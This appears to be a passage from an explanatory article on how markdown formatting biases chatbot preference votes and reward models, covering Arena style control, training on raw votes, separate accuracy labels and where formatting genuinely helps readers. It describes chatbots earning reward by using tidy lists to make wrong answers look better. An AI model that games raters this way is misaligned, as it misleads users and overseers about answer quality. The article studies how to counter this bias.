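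Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, and each g measures how much a style feature helps an answer win. The regression estimates them all together from the votes. It can separate a model's quality from its style because each model's answers vary in length and formatting from prompt to prompt.

Suppose that model A wins 64% of its comparisons with model B, which is 0.58 in log-odds. If its extra formatting accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.28 corresponds to a win rate of 57% between answers in the same style. (These numbers are invented.)

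The ranking, now called Arena, still has a description of the method on its site. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second voting leaderboard that controls for length, markdown and how long an answer takes to load.

Style control corrects the ranking on average but doesn't change the votes, so votes for wrong answers in tidy lists remain in the data. The regression also treats formatting as a fixed advantage, whether or not an answer contains an error. It has no term for errors that become harder to find in a list, so a chatbot that makes many such errors gets the same adjustment as one that makes none.

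Developers can use Chatbot Arena votes to train models as well as rank them. Wen and colleagues built their general reward model from 38,716 Chatbot Arena pairs, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that unequal access to its data lets some developers tailor their models to the site. Training on the raw votes teaches a model the voters' preference for style, even if the public ranking corrects for it. Developers could include the same four style terms when training the reward model, but the terms would again remove only the bonus for style.

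### Asking about accuracy separately

Separate accuracy labels deal with errors that a rater notices but forgives. Raters judge whether an answer contains an error separately from which answer is more useful, either by answering two questions or by dividing the two judgments between different raters. The developer can then decide how much an error should count instead of leaving that to each rater's overall impression.

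Some evidence suggests that asking raters about each quality separately weakens the influence of formatting. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the average rating decided which answer won. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in these labels than in collections that asked only for an overall choice. But separate scores are not always enough. In the same study, ArmoRM, a reward model that combines scores for several qualities, chose lists only 50.5% of the time but bold text 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that a separate correctness score failed to distinguish right maths answers from wrong ones.

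Asking raters to judge accuracy does not help if they cannot see the error. Developers would also need to change how raters check answers, for example by supplying sources, running the code or restoring the missing steps of a shortened list. Wen and colleagues showed what reliable labels could achieve when they rewarded true correctness, but they already had answers and tests that settled what was correct. Equally reliable labels are much more expensive to obtain for most questions that people ask chatbots.

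Against the three effects of formatting, the four responses compare as follows:

| Response | Formatting preference | Leniency | Lost sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove marks before rating | Removes it | Removes it | Helps, unless the list left out steps |
| Match layouts within pairs | Removes it | Makes it equal for both answers | No help |
| Style control | Removes it from average rankings | May reduce it in rankings | No help |
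| Separate accuracy labels | Keeps it apart from accuracy | Helps if known right and wrong answers set the threshold | Helps only with better checking |

### Keeping formatting that readers find useful

A developer who removes every preference for markdown may remove something readers want. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by adding pairs in which the losing answer had extra structure. For structure, this increased the models' disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' original preference had already matched people's. That is a difference of about five pairs out of only 100, so the harm is uncertain. But the correction did not help with structure, although it clearly helped with jargon and vagueness.

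Readers differ in how much formatting they want. Soumik and his volunteer chose markdown only 57% of the time, far less often than the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. The questions and instructions also differed. A recipe probably benefits more from numbered steps than a short piece of advice does, and a single bonus for markdown cannot reflect that. A developer could learn where formatting helps by collecting labels that compare the same content in two layouts, separately for different kinds of question.

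A developer could then use these layout labels to choose between equally accurate answers, and use separate accuracy labels to judge which answers are right. The developer could also reward lists that keep their inputs and reasons, since such lists may be easier to check than either a paragraph or a shortened list. Training would still increase the use of markdown, but a chatbot would get little extra reward for using it to make a wrong answer look better.
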